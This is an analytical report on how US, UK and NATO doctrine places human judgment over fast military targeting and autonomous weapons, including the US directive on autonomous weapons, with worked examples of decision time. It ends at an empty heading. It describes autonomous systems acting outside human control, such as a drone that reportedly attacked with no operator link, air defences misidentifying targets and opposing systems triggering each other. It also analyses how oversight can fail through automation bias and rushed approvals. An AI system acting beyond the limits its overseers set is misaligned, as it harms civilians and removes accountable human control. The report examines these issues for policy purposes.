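# Where Military Doctrines Place the Human in Machine-Speed Decision Loops

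## Command, control and the points at which a person can decide

Command and control is the military term for how people direct armed forces. It covers who may give orders, how orders reach units, and how commanders learn what happened. Software now does part of this work. It sorts sensor data, ranks targets and proposes plans, and in some weapons it picks the target and attacks. In a machine-speed decision loop, computers handle so many of the steps between spotting a target and hitting it that the sequence can run faster than a person can follow.

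The United States, China, the United Kingdom and NATO all hold that people stay in command of such forces. That position allows very different arrangements. A person might approve every attack, watch a machine as it attacks and stop it when it errs, or set the limits beforehand and wait for the result.

### Command and control

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) reproduces NATO's definition of command as the authority vested in a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. It also reproduces NATO's definition of control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of others not normally under that commander, including responsibility for implementing orders. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate,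 human activity" that carries personal responsibility and accountability, while control is often exercised by staff.

A Brookings Institution glossary (2024), compiled by American experts for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. The "personnel or systems" that carry out control often act on the commander's behalf without holding that authority themselves.

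On the Brookings reading, the words "or systems" mean that a computer assigning drones to targets is exercising control, while the commander who switched it on still holds command. NATO's wording is stricter because it makes control an authority of the commander too, but it doesn't stop the commander from exercising that authority through software. A promise to keep humans in command therefore establishes who answers for an attack, but not whether that person ever looked at the target.

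### The OODA loop

The best-known model of military decision-making is the OODA loop, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. It has four steps: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. The usual lesson is that the side that completes the loop faster wins. NATO similarly ties successful command and control to understanding the operating environment faster than the opponent, but it uses Boyd's model to show where a force can influence other people's choices.

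The UK Ministry of Defence considers the decision loop broadly suited to situations where planners can assume predictable cause and effect, but doubts that it applies as well elsewhere. In complex situations, where planners can't make that assumption, it recommends probing first, seeing what happens and adjusting. In chaotic ones, responses become more instinctive. Automation that speeds up sensing and shooting therefore helps when somebody already knows what a good response looks like. Otherwise, it only makes someone choose sooner without that knowledge.

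### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Boyd's loop describes a decision-maker, while the kill chain describes what happens to a target. The UK Ministry of Defence, following the American writer Christian Brose, divides the kill chain into three steps: understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists seven steps for fast-moving cases: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, and assess.

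Suppose an air campaign is under way and an enemy surface-to-air missile battery switches on its radar. People made several decisions about this battery before any sensor detected it. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approved the rules of engagement and a list of broad target sets, including "air defence forces". Within those sets, the joint task force commander designated time-sensitive targets, which usually warrant immediate attack. For each type of target, the commander set how certain the identification must be, how much collateral damage is acceptable and which officer may approve the attack.

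NATO publishes a sample table of such choices. A high-threat missile battery ranks first, ahead of all planned targets. A component commander, such as the head of the air forces, may approve the attack, and the guidance is to engage with any available asset if the battery threatens the flying programme or soon will. An attack on a loaded Scud missile launcher needs approval from the joint task force commander, and an attack on an enemy's political leadership needs approval from the alliance's supreme commander in Europe.

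Then the chain itself starts:

- **Find.** A sensor picks up the battery, and staff decide whether it deserves a departure from the existing plan.
- **Fix.** Specialists identify it, measure its coordinates and estimate how long the opportunity will last.
- **Track.** Sensors stay on it, and staff watch for civilians nearby.
- **Target.** Staff check the collateral damage estimate, the rules of engagement and the position of friendly forces. The component commander gives final approval, and staff task a weapon.
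- **Engage.** A crew releases the weapon while others monitor the attack.
- **Exploit and assess.** Staff follow up any opening the strike has created and judge whether it worked, and someone decides whether to strike again.

Releasing the weapon is a separate decision. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the launcher can hold fire, and under NATO's procedure a superior's approval does not relieve lower commanders of their own legal responsibilities. Aborting after release is another decision, but only some weapons allow it. An operator can steer some missiles away while a data link holds, but an artillery shell cannot be recalled. NATO's account of the engage step mentions monitoring but does not list an abort as a separate decision.

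People who decide later in this sequence can know more about the particular target but have less time to use that knowledge. The council that approved "air defence forces" perhaps had weeks to decide but knew nothing about this battery, while the pilot may be looking straight at it.

NATO uses a slower process, deliberate targeting, for targets it knows about in advance. Boards validate the targets, and a prioritised list amounts to a formal order to engage them. The seven-step chain is part of dynamic targeting, which usually covers the current 24 hours. NATO calls attacks that are too immediate for either process combat engagements, and leaves them to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Its targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or restrict self-defence. The approval chain is therefore most extensive where there is time for it, and much of the fastest fighting,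 where the case for automation is strongest, falls outside it.

### Mission command

Long before commanders could delegate to machines, they could not approve everything personally. Western armed forces address this through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to them. NATO treats mission command as its basic philosophy of command and bases it on mutual trust. Subordinates must be willing to take responsibility, superiors must accept mistakes, and commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* says airmen should train to carry out missions even when isolated from higher-level decision makers. The service's *Command and Control* summarizes this approach as "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution", which separates command from control in the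 same way that automation does.

A footnote in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) lists centralised command, command by veto and decentralised command as examples of command style. These are styles for commanding human subordinates, but each has a close counterpart in how people oversee machines.

Delegating to a weapon that works within preset limits is only partly comparable to delegating to a lieutenant. A lieutenant who finds the situation changed can consider what the commander was trying to achieve and act on that, which is why NATO wants commanders to state their purpose. The lieutenant can also face a court martial. The weapon has only its preset limits to follow and bears no responsibility.

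### Three ways to oversee a machine

Per-strike approval, usually called "human in the loop", requires a person to authorise each attack before it happens. Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the machine attacks unless a person stops it. With limits set in advance, a person fixes the targets, area, duration and conditions, and the machine acts within them. The three arrangements differ in the information, time and communications they require.

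| Design | What the person must know | When the person needs time | Communications | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-strike approval | What this target is and what surrounds it now | Before each attack | Two-way, until approval | No attack |
| Supervision with a veto | What the machine is about to do, and signs that it is wrong | Between the first sign of error and the last moment to stop | Continuous while the machine operates | The attack goes ahead, unless designers made the machine stop |
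| Limits set in advance | What will be in the area for the whole period | Before launch | None after launch | The attack goes ahead within the limits |

Per-strike approval works only if staff can send the approver the relevant information, the approver can judge it, and the answer can come back and the weapon arrive while the target is still there. Under a veto, the attack proceeds unless the supervisor stops it, so the supervisor does nothing in the normal case. To stop a mistaken attack, the supervisor has to notice the error, understand it and get a stop command through before the attack becomes irreversible. The machine's speed limits the time available to do this.

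When a commander sets a weapon's limits in advance, no one has to react at machine speed, but the commander must predict the conditions the weapon will meet. Prediction is easy when the weapon attacks only warship radars in an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but hard when it hunts vehicles around a town for a day. The longer the gap between setting the limits and the attack, the more conditions may have changed from what the commander assumed.

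The last column of the table explains much of the military interest in the third design. Jamming the radio link disables a force that needs approval for each strike, but one that uses preset limits keeps working. The UK Ministry of Defence expects adversaries to attack communications to isolate decision-makers, and wants ways of operating that work with intermittent data. Weapons that use the third design already exist. According to the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator link.

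None of the three designs guarantees that a person exercises real judgement. The Brookings Institution glossary lists three components of "meaningful human control": operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. Even per-strike approval, which seems the safest way to meet the first condition, may meet it in form only if an officer clicks through a list that software has ranked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to this risk. A commander who sets narrow limits after a week's study might come closer to making an informed, conscious decision.

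### Why "in the loop" is ambiguous

The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify which loop the person is in. A commander who approves a prioritised target list is in the planning loop, but may not be supervising when a weapon later engages a target on that list. The UK Ministry of Defence writes of using AI to support "operational planning and human-in-the-loop decision-making" in a passage about allocating resources to activities. The passage does not promise that a person will approve each strike, though a reader could take it that way.

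One approval can also cover many attacks. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. But a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In the article's hypothetical example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones seek out and attack each tank individually.

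A weapon may be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter arrangement in which the operator makes the final call to engage or abort once the drone has identified a potential target. Just Security points out that, by this account, users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence comes from the company itself, and the restraint depends on system design and operating procedure, which people can change.

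STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, states that a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described the drone's use against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. STM disputes this. Inspecting the drone would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on what its users allowed it to do in those attacks.

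### What each kind of text can prove

Hardware reveals little about its intended use, so much of the evidence on where militaries mean to place the human comes from what they write. These writings vary greatly in authority.

A binding directive ranks highest because officials and officers must follow it, which makes it good evidence of what a defence ministry currently requires and permits. It does not show whether units comply, and it can change quickly. Just Security reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

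Approved doctrine shows how a force officially expects to fight, though it leaves room for judgement and, in an alliance, for dissent. NATO members approved the alliance's 2021 targeting doctrine, but the United States attached ten reservations, and in one it reserved the right to follow American doctrine in coalition targeting. Britain adds its own passages to NATO's top-level doctrine, and British forces follow these where terms or processes differ. An agreed alliance text is therefore weak evidence of any single member's position on a contested point.

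A concept paper shows what an institution is considering and may pay for, but it is commonly mistaken for a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its 2025 paper as a conceptual basis to inform developments until about 2030, and warns that it has not committed to any of the further work the paper lists.

Think-tank studies carry even less authority, because no military has to follow them. The Brookings Institution experts state that none of their definitions is official or authoritative. Such studies are good evidence of how informed outsiders understand a military, and sometimes of ideas that officials later adopt.

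A journal article shows that its author holds a view. If the author is a serving officer and the journal belongs to the armed forces, it also suggests that the view is acceptable in professional debate. Many articles that reach the same view over several years are better evidence than one, but they still show only what is being debated, not what has been decided. Newspaper commentary is the weakest of these sources, even in a military's own newspaper, because editors choose it for its effect on readers, including some abroad.

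The ranking matters most where a military keeps its doctrine secret. Outsiders then have only the lower-ranked texts to work from, so a confident statement about that military's plans may rest on little more than what a few of its officers have published.

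## How much time a person has to decide

Someone who must approve or stop an attack may have eight seconds or several days, depending on the decision. An engagement lasts seconds, while a weapon closes on its target or a crew tries to shoot down an incoming one. Targeting takes minutes to hours, from when staff take an interest in a target until somebody approves or drops it. Campaign planning takes hours to days, while a commander and staff work out what to attack and in what order.

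Physics sets some short deadlines, because nobody can slow an incoming missile. The enemy sets others, for instance by driving a rocket launcher out of sight. The rest are avoidable, because a commander or a ministry has chosen to go faster than physics or the enemy requires.

| Clock | Usual length | What usually sets the deadline | What would give a person longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Seconds | Physics, when defending against an incoming weapon | Sensors that see farther |
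| Targeting | Minutes to hours | The enemy, for targets that move; choice, for targets that don't | More reviewers or fewer targets |
| Campaign planning | Hours to days | The enemy's tempo and the commander's wish to stay ahead of it | An earlier start or a slower operation |

### Engagement: a missile over the horizon

One example is a warship defending itself against a missile that flies just above the waves. The figures here are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real ship or missile.

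Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is fairly close. RF Essentials, a trade site for radio engineers, gives the maximum detection distance as √(2Rkh₁) + √(2Rkh₂). Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target, and k, usually 4/3, allows for the atmosphere bending the beam slightly downwards. With the heights in metres, this reduces to:

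distance in km ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar antenna 20 m above the sea can pick up a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km away. If the crew must hit the missile at least 5 km away, it covers 22.6 km between appearing and reaching that point. If the radar and its software take 10 seconds to detect and classify the missile, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly out, the person has the missile's flight time over those 22.6 km, minus 15 seconds, to decide.

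| Missile speed | Time to cover 22.6 km | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 75 s | About 60 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 23 s | About 8 s |
| 1,500 m/s | 15 s | Nothing |

In those eight seconds, an officer has to read the display, rule out an airliner, decide and press the button. If four missiles appear together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has two seconds for each. The calculation also leaves no time to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses.

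Physics fixes this deadline once the missile has appeared, but a navy determines part of it years earlier, when it decides what to buy. Mounting the radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would extend the horizon to about 235 km and give the person roughly 215 seconds against the 1,000 m/s missile instead of eight. That assumes the radar can distinguish the missile from the waves at that range and pass the track to the ship, which is a lot to assume.

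Where no one has made time for a person to decide, crews already let machines act. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes automated air defences as completing engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits and according to parameters that a person set in advance. Such systems can still misidentify targets, as accidents with the American Patriot and Aegis air defences showed.

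This reasoning doesn't apply to every engagement. When a drone is circling above a parked truck, there is no incoming missile, and the operator can usually take another minute to decide.

### What a person can take in

Whether eight seconds or sixty is enough depends on how fast people can understand a scene they weren't following. Some of the most useful measurements come from research on automated cars, which studies drivers who must suddenly take over after reading or watching a video.

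*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review defines takeover time as ending when the driver first deliberately turns the wheel or presses the brake. A short takeover time therefore shows only that a driver started to act quickly, which can be well before they understand what is going on.

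In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding directly by showing 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the cars they had seen on an overhead view and estimated how fast each was moving relative to their own car. Errors about the number and position of the cars stopped shrinking once clips reached around 7 to 12 seconds, but errors about relative speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

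On those figures, an officer with eight seconds could press a button in time but would have only just worked out where everything was. Sixty seconds looks workable for a single missile. The comparison with drivers is rough, though. Air-defence crews may be faster because they train for the task and their displays show a track's speed as a number, so they don't have to judge it by eye. They may be slower because drivers have seen thousands of roads, and other drivers don't disguise what they are, as an enemy might.

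Liang and colleagues add three findings relevant to designing a veto. Drivers given tight deadlines tend to take over quickly but badly, so a fast reaction is poor evidence that the person had enough time. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, and a system designed around the average gives them too little time. Drivers may also mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

### Targeting: who decided on twenty seconds?

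Targeting decisions allow more time but are harder. In British practice, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the troops who rely on it for intelligence. No rule determines whether to accept those risks, and people need just as long to think them through when a computer finds the target sooner.

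The enemy sets the deadline for striking a missile launcher that fires and drives away, whereas a bridge can still be struck tomorrow. People in the American debate disagree about how much of the pressure to act quickly is imposed from outside. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the US Army's use of AI targeting software in support of Ukraine, told the journalist Katrina Manson that adversaries "are going to choose for you that you have to do this" (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, treats speed as more of a choice. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him on "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". Donahue's point is convincing for the launcher but much less so for the bridge.

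The number of targets can also limit the time available for each decision. Retired general Michael Kurilla has described an American system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, which his successor used in the 2026 Iran campaign. If a proper check took one person 10 minutes, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 10,000 minutes, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could finish in under six hours. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts from an actual conflict of officers approving a targeting system's outputs in 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

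The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of a shift, divided by the number of targets:

| Targets a day | Reviewers, each on an eight-hour shift | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | About 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 21 | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 42 | 10 minutes |

More targets mean shorter reviews only if the number of reviewers doesn't keep up. A command that can hit a thousand targets a day would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to give each target a 10-minute review, which is not a large staff. Even if an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a policy adviser each spent 10 minutes on every target, the command would need only about 63. A 20-second review of a building is therefore the result of a staffing decision.

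Hiring more people to check targets only partly helps, because targets arrive in bursts and training a lawyer in the law of armed conflict takes years. Rules such as NATO's reserve the final signature for particular officers, which makes it the tightest constraint. However many people a commander adds, the commander must still either sign faster or delegate the power to sign.

Militaries, meanwhile, have an incentive to use smaller staffs. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people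 made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco doesn't claim that 20 people would, so this figure too is only an illustration.

A command can shrink its staff without cutting the time for judgement, because much of the older work was clerical. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whom Lyngaas also quotes, described people moving detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems. Software that takes over this copying can leave the reviewer's 10 minutes intact, and a command could reassign the people it frees to review targets. Lyngaas reports that more data created a need for more people to review and approve targets. The number of people who examine targets, and how long they spend on them, is therefore more informative than the total size of the cell.

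### Planning: where experienced people spend their time

Planning a campaign takes whole staffs and has no obvious laboratory equivalent. The closest evidence comes from a smaller problem studied by Kobus, Proctor and colleagues (2000) in *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment*. They put 52 US Marines, one at a time, in a simulated command post. Each played a battalion commander who learns on the eve of an offensive that the enemy holds ground he thought was friendly. The Marine had to assess the situation, choose a course of action and write brief orders.

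The whole task took about 15 minutes on average when the early information was good and 25 when it was patchy. Marines with more command-post experience spent longer assessing the situation than those with less (12.6 minutes versus 7.7), but chose a course of action faster (3.1 minutes versus 6.8). Of the more experienced group, 87% chose the course that a tactics textbook recommended, compared with 48% of the less experienced group. The two groups were about equally confident in their plans.

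These groups were small, and a textbook answer is only one standard of a good plan. Still, the result suggests that a compressed schedule would do its damage at the start, where experienced officers are slow because they are working out what is happening. That is also the part that looks most like delay to someone timing them. Nobody could tell from an officer's confidence that the assessment had been too short.

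A real planning staff can often gain time by starting before the crisis, which an air-defence crew can't do. Planners can use some of that time to help people who must decide faster, for example by settling in advance what a ship's defences may shoot at.

### Does the faster side win?

The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, in a footnote reproduced in Tom Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, attributes to Boyd the claim that whoever consistently completes the decision cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle. Because every action changes the situation, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists, until events overwhelm it. Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to prove decisive as militaries adopt AI. If that's right, human oversight brings a military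 disadvantage. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) states that direct human control cancels the advantage that the machine's speed was supposed to provide.

The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told commanders in a January memorandum on AI that "speed wins". The phrase refers to how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, not to how quickly an officer approves a strike. But the department also wants monthly figures on operational cycle time from its leading AI projects, one of which covers AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the kill chain. Staff who know the department is measuring their cycle time may well shorten their reviews without being ordered to.

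Critics of the race for speed often draw on Boyd too. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch strategic studies institute, Boyd thought the real advantage came from disrupting how an adversary makes sense of events, with speed as only part of that. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay from a NATO-accredited air power centre, adds that a force can run through its own loop so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage.

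*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) offers a more constructive version. It covers operations to influence what people think, where opinion keeps shifting while a headquarters deliberates. A staff that assesses the situation only once, early on, may issue an order suited to conditions that no longer hold. The paper proposes that machines watch continuously and carry out decisions quickly, while a person sets the bounds and keeps direct control of the decision itself. The two camps disagree about which steps to accelerate, but Annett's name on both essays suggests that they are closer than they sound.

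Advocates of speed are plainly right about incoming missiles, since a correct decision that comes too late is useless. Their case is weaker when a decision already comes before the deadline set by physics or the enemy. Approving an attack on a bridge in 20 seconds instead of 10 minutes gains little by itself. Their best reply is that even buildings become time-sensitive targets in a large attack, because a force that hits a thousand targets on the first day leaves the enemy no time to empty its headquarters and depots. That is a real advantage, but a force could achieve it equally well by adding reviewers instead of shortening reviews.

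Speed also creates a danger that more staff cannot remove. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), an article in the US Army War College's online journal, describes systems that forecast an event and act once their confidence passes a threshold. White accepts that such systems help against rapid threats, but warns that an enemy can deceive them, that rare events can cause them to err, and that two opposing systems can trigger each other. Johnson, in a critique of automating the OODA loop, doubts that confining AI to tactical decisions would do much to contain its strategic effects. A crew with eight seconds to decide may have good reason to let the machine fire, but if the other side's machine fires back, the two governments can be in a crisis before their planners have met to discuss it.

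## United States policy and targeting doctrine

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person may exercise that judgment seconds or days before an attack. The directive also permits some weapons that attack without anyone looking at the particular target.

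The directive is less strict than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the 2012 version, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". That phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't contain it either. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw no major new limits on developing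 autonomous weapons.

### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, but they get different treatment.

| Category | Who selects the target | What an operator can do after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies with the weapon | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the engagement | Needed, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
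| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Nothing, unless designers provide a way | Needed, except for some non-lethal uses |

When an operator selects a group of targets, it must be a specific group rather than a category such as a model of tank. A missile that a crew fires at four tanks the crew has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of the same model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

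Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch and may attack any suitable object that comes into the seeker's view. The directive classifies weapons partly by how people use them, so it still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends on how its users intend to use it. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs review, but one whose users intend it to attack only targets selected by an operator does not. This distinction matters for weapons such as Anduril's Altius drones, which can do more on their own than their operators reportedly allow. Because nobody can determine users' intent by inspecting the hardware, the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require officials to document any finding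 that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. The last is probably the most important for machine-speed targeting, because it covers targeting software such as Maven, described earlier, which doesn't fire anything. A command could let such software propose a thousand targets, have officers approve each one in 20 seconds and attack them with guided bombs. The bombs would count as semi-autonomous because an officer had selected every target, and no senior official would have to review the arrangement.

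NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as not covering the use of AI or specific ways to test it. That is fair for decision-support software but too broad for weapons, since the 2023 text sets testing requirements for weapons that contain AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close the gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, more modestly recommends that the Pentagon's AI office pay for teams at the major commands to help with data and evaluation. These teams would help people already using the software find out how well it works, which is easier to do during a war than adding the check before use that the CSIS proposal would require.

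### Taking a drone through the procedure

Suppose a company proposes a drone that crews launch into a 20-kilometre square, where it searches for two hours and attacks any mobile missile launcher it recognises. The drone is autonomous because it searches for a type of target rather than a particular group. The company omits a radio link to resist jamming, so nobody can supervise the drone and the exemptions for supervised weapons don't apply.

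Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Because this wording includes planning, the commander's choice of the square, the two hours and the type of launcher can count towards that judgment.

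The officials also check that the drone will complete its attacks within the time and area its users intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. This drone has no link to an operator, so its designers must make it end the engagement. The remaining checks cover the risk to anything that isn't a target (such as a fuel lorry with an outline like a launcher's), protection against tampering and hacking, plans for testing, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

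Testing has to be realistic and assume an enemy who adapts, so testers would need to try decoys, camouflage and whatever else an enemy could practicably do. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone with new data. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

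The directive sets no specific threshold for passing tests. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The directive says this doesn't mean removing all risk by never engaging targets. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. But reviewers must decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable, and the directive doesn't require them to publish a figure.

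The drone's controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most of this matters before launch for this drone, but during the fight for a supervised weapon. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to read the display and respond, so a display could meet every requirement and still leave a ship's officer with eight seconds to do both.

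The drone then needs a second approval before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers now require demonstrated results instead of plans. They verify that operators are adequately trained, that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and that lawyers have finished their review. Fielding means operational use, so a service could fly the drone in tests, exercises and experiments without this second approval.

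Approval covers a defined use. If engineers substantially change the algorithms, or commanders want to send the drone into a city when officials approved it for open country, the drone may need both reviews again. Combatant commanders, who direct American operations in a region or specialised field, must use it in line with its design, testing and approval. These rules are stricter than they first appear because they apply to the combination of weapon, target and setting. They also rely heavily on commanders to recognise when a new setting is different enough to require new reviews.

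If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. With a waiver, the drone must still meet the requirements for human judgment and testing, but the senior officials don't have to verify that it does.

### Defending against fast attacks

An operator-supervised weapon doesn't need senior review if it is used for local defence of a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or an occupied installation, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It may select only materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles, as its targets, which excludes a sentry gun that selects people.

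The exemption exists for cases like the sea-skimming missile in the previous section, the fastest version of which left an officer no time to decide. A weapon can count as "operator-supervised" even if the operator has no time to stop the first shot, because the definition requires only that operators can step in and end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the system shoots down one of the ship's own drones, the crew can switch it off before it fires at a friendly helicopter, but supervision comes too late if the first mistake is shooting down an airliner.

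These weapons are exempt from the senior review, but their developers must still meet the directive's requirements for human judgment, testing and usable controls. This seems a sensible compromise for defense against incoming missiles, because the target is usually distinctive, the area is small, and waiting for approval could kill the people on board.

The same reasoning gives less support to another exemption, for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. The clause doesn't limit the exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon on an uncrewed boat could therefore fire at a slowly approaching vessel, even with no crew on the boat to save and perhaps several minutes to call an operator. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as unreliable communications, but the directive doesn't give one. As militaries buy more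 uncrewed vehicles, this exemption will cover more weapons.

### The argument over "appropriate"

Pentagon officials have been fairly open about the difference between judgment and approval. Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, said at a 2024 symposium that the military could no longer put a person into each decision a machine makes, according to The Washington Times (2024). He added that someone would always be accountable. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told reporters at the same event that the department was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

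Critics object that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". The reviewers of the imaginary drone could allow it to hunt for two hours or two days, and they couldn't tell from the human-judgment clause alone which was too long. In a law journal article, *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" instead. Although "meaningful" is no more precise by itself, the three components that the Brookings experts listed would at least give a reviewer something to check.

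*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a more practical criticism. It argues that autonomy is most useful where AI models are most fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias and no person is available as a backstop. A targeting model trained in one environment can produce wrong results with high confidence in another, and according to the paper, operators are unlikely to notice. If that's right, reviewers could choose a level of human judgment that was appropriate in the trials but far too low in the war. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and later monitoring address this problem, but they can't guarantee that anyone will predict the next war's conditions.

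American officials reply that the right level of human judgment varies with context. They have a point, because no single level would suit both missile defence and drone strikes in towns. If a crew had to approve every shot at incoming missiles, some missiles would get through. A drone released over a town under the looser rules that suit missile defence would probably kill civilians.

This reply rebuts the demand for a single standard, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon can't write several. The Pentagon's exemption for missile defence already specifies the kind of target, the purpose, the type of attack and the operator's power to intervene. Similar rules could cover weapons that search for their own targets, perhaps allowing longer searches at sea than near towns. These limits would need regular updating, and some would turn out to be wrong. At present, what counts as "appropriate"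 depends in practice on what three senior officials will approve.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

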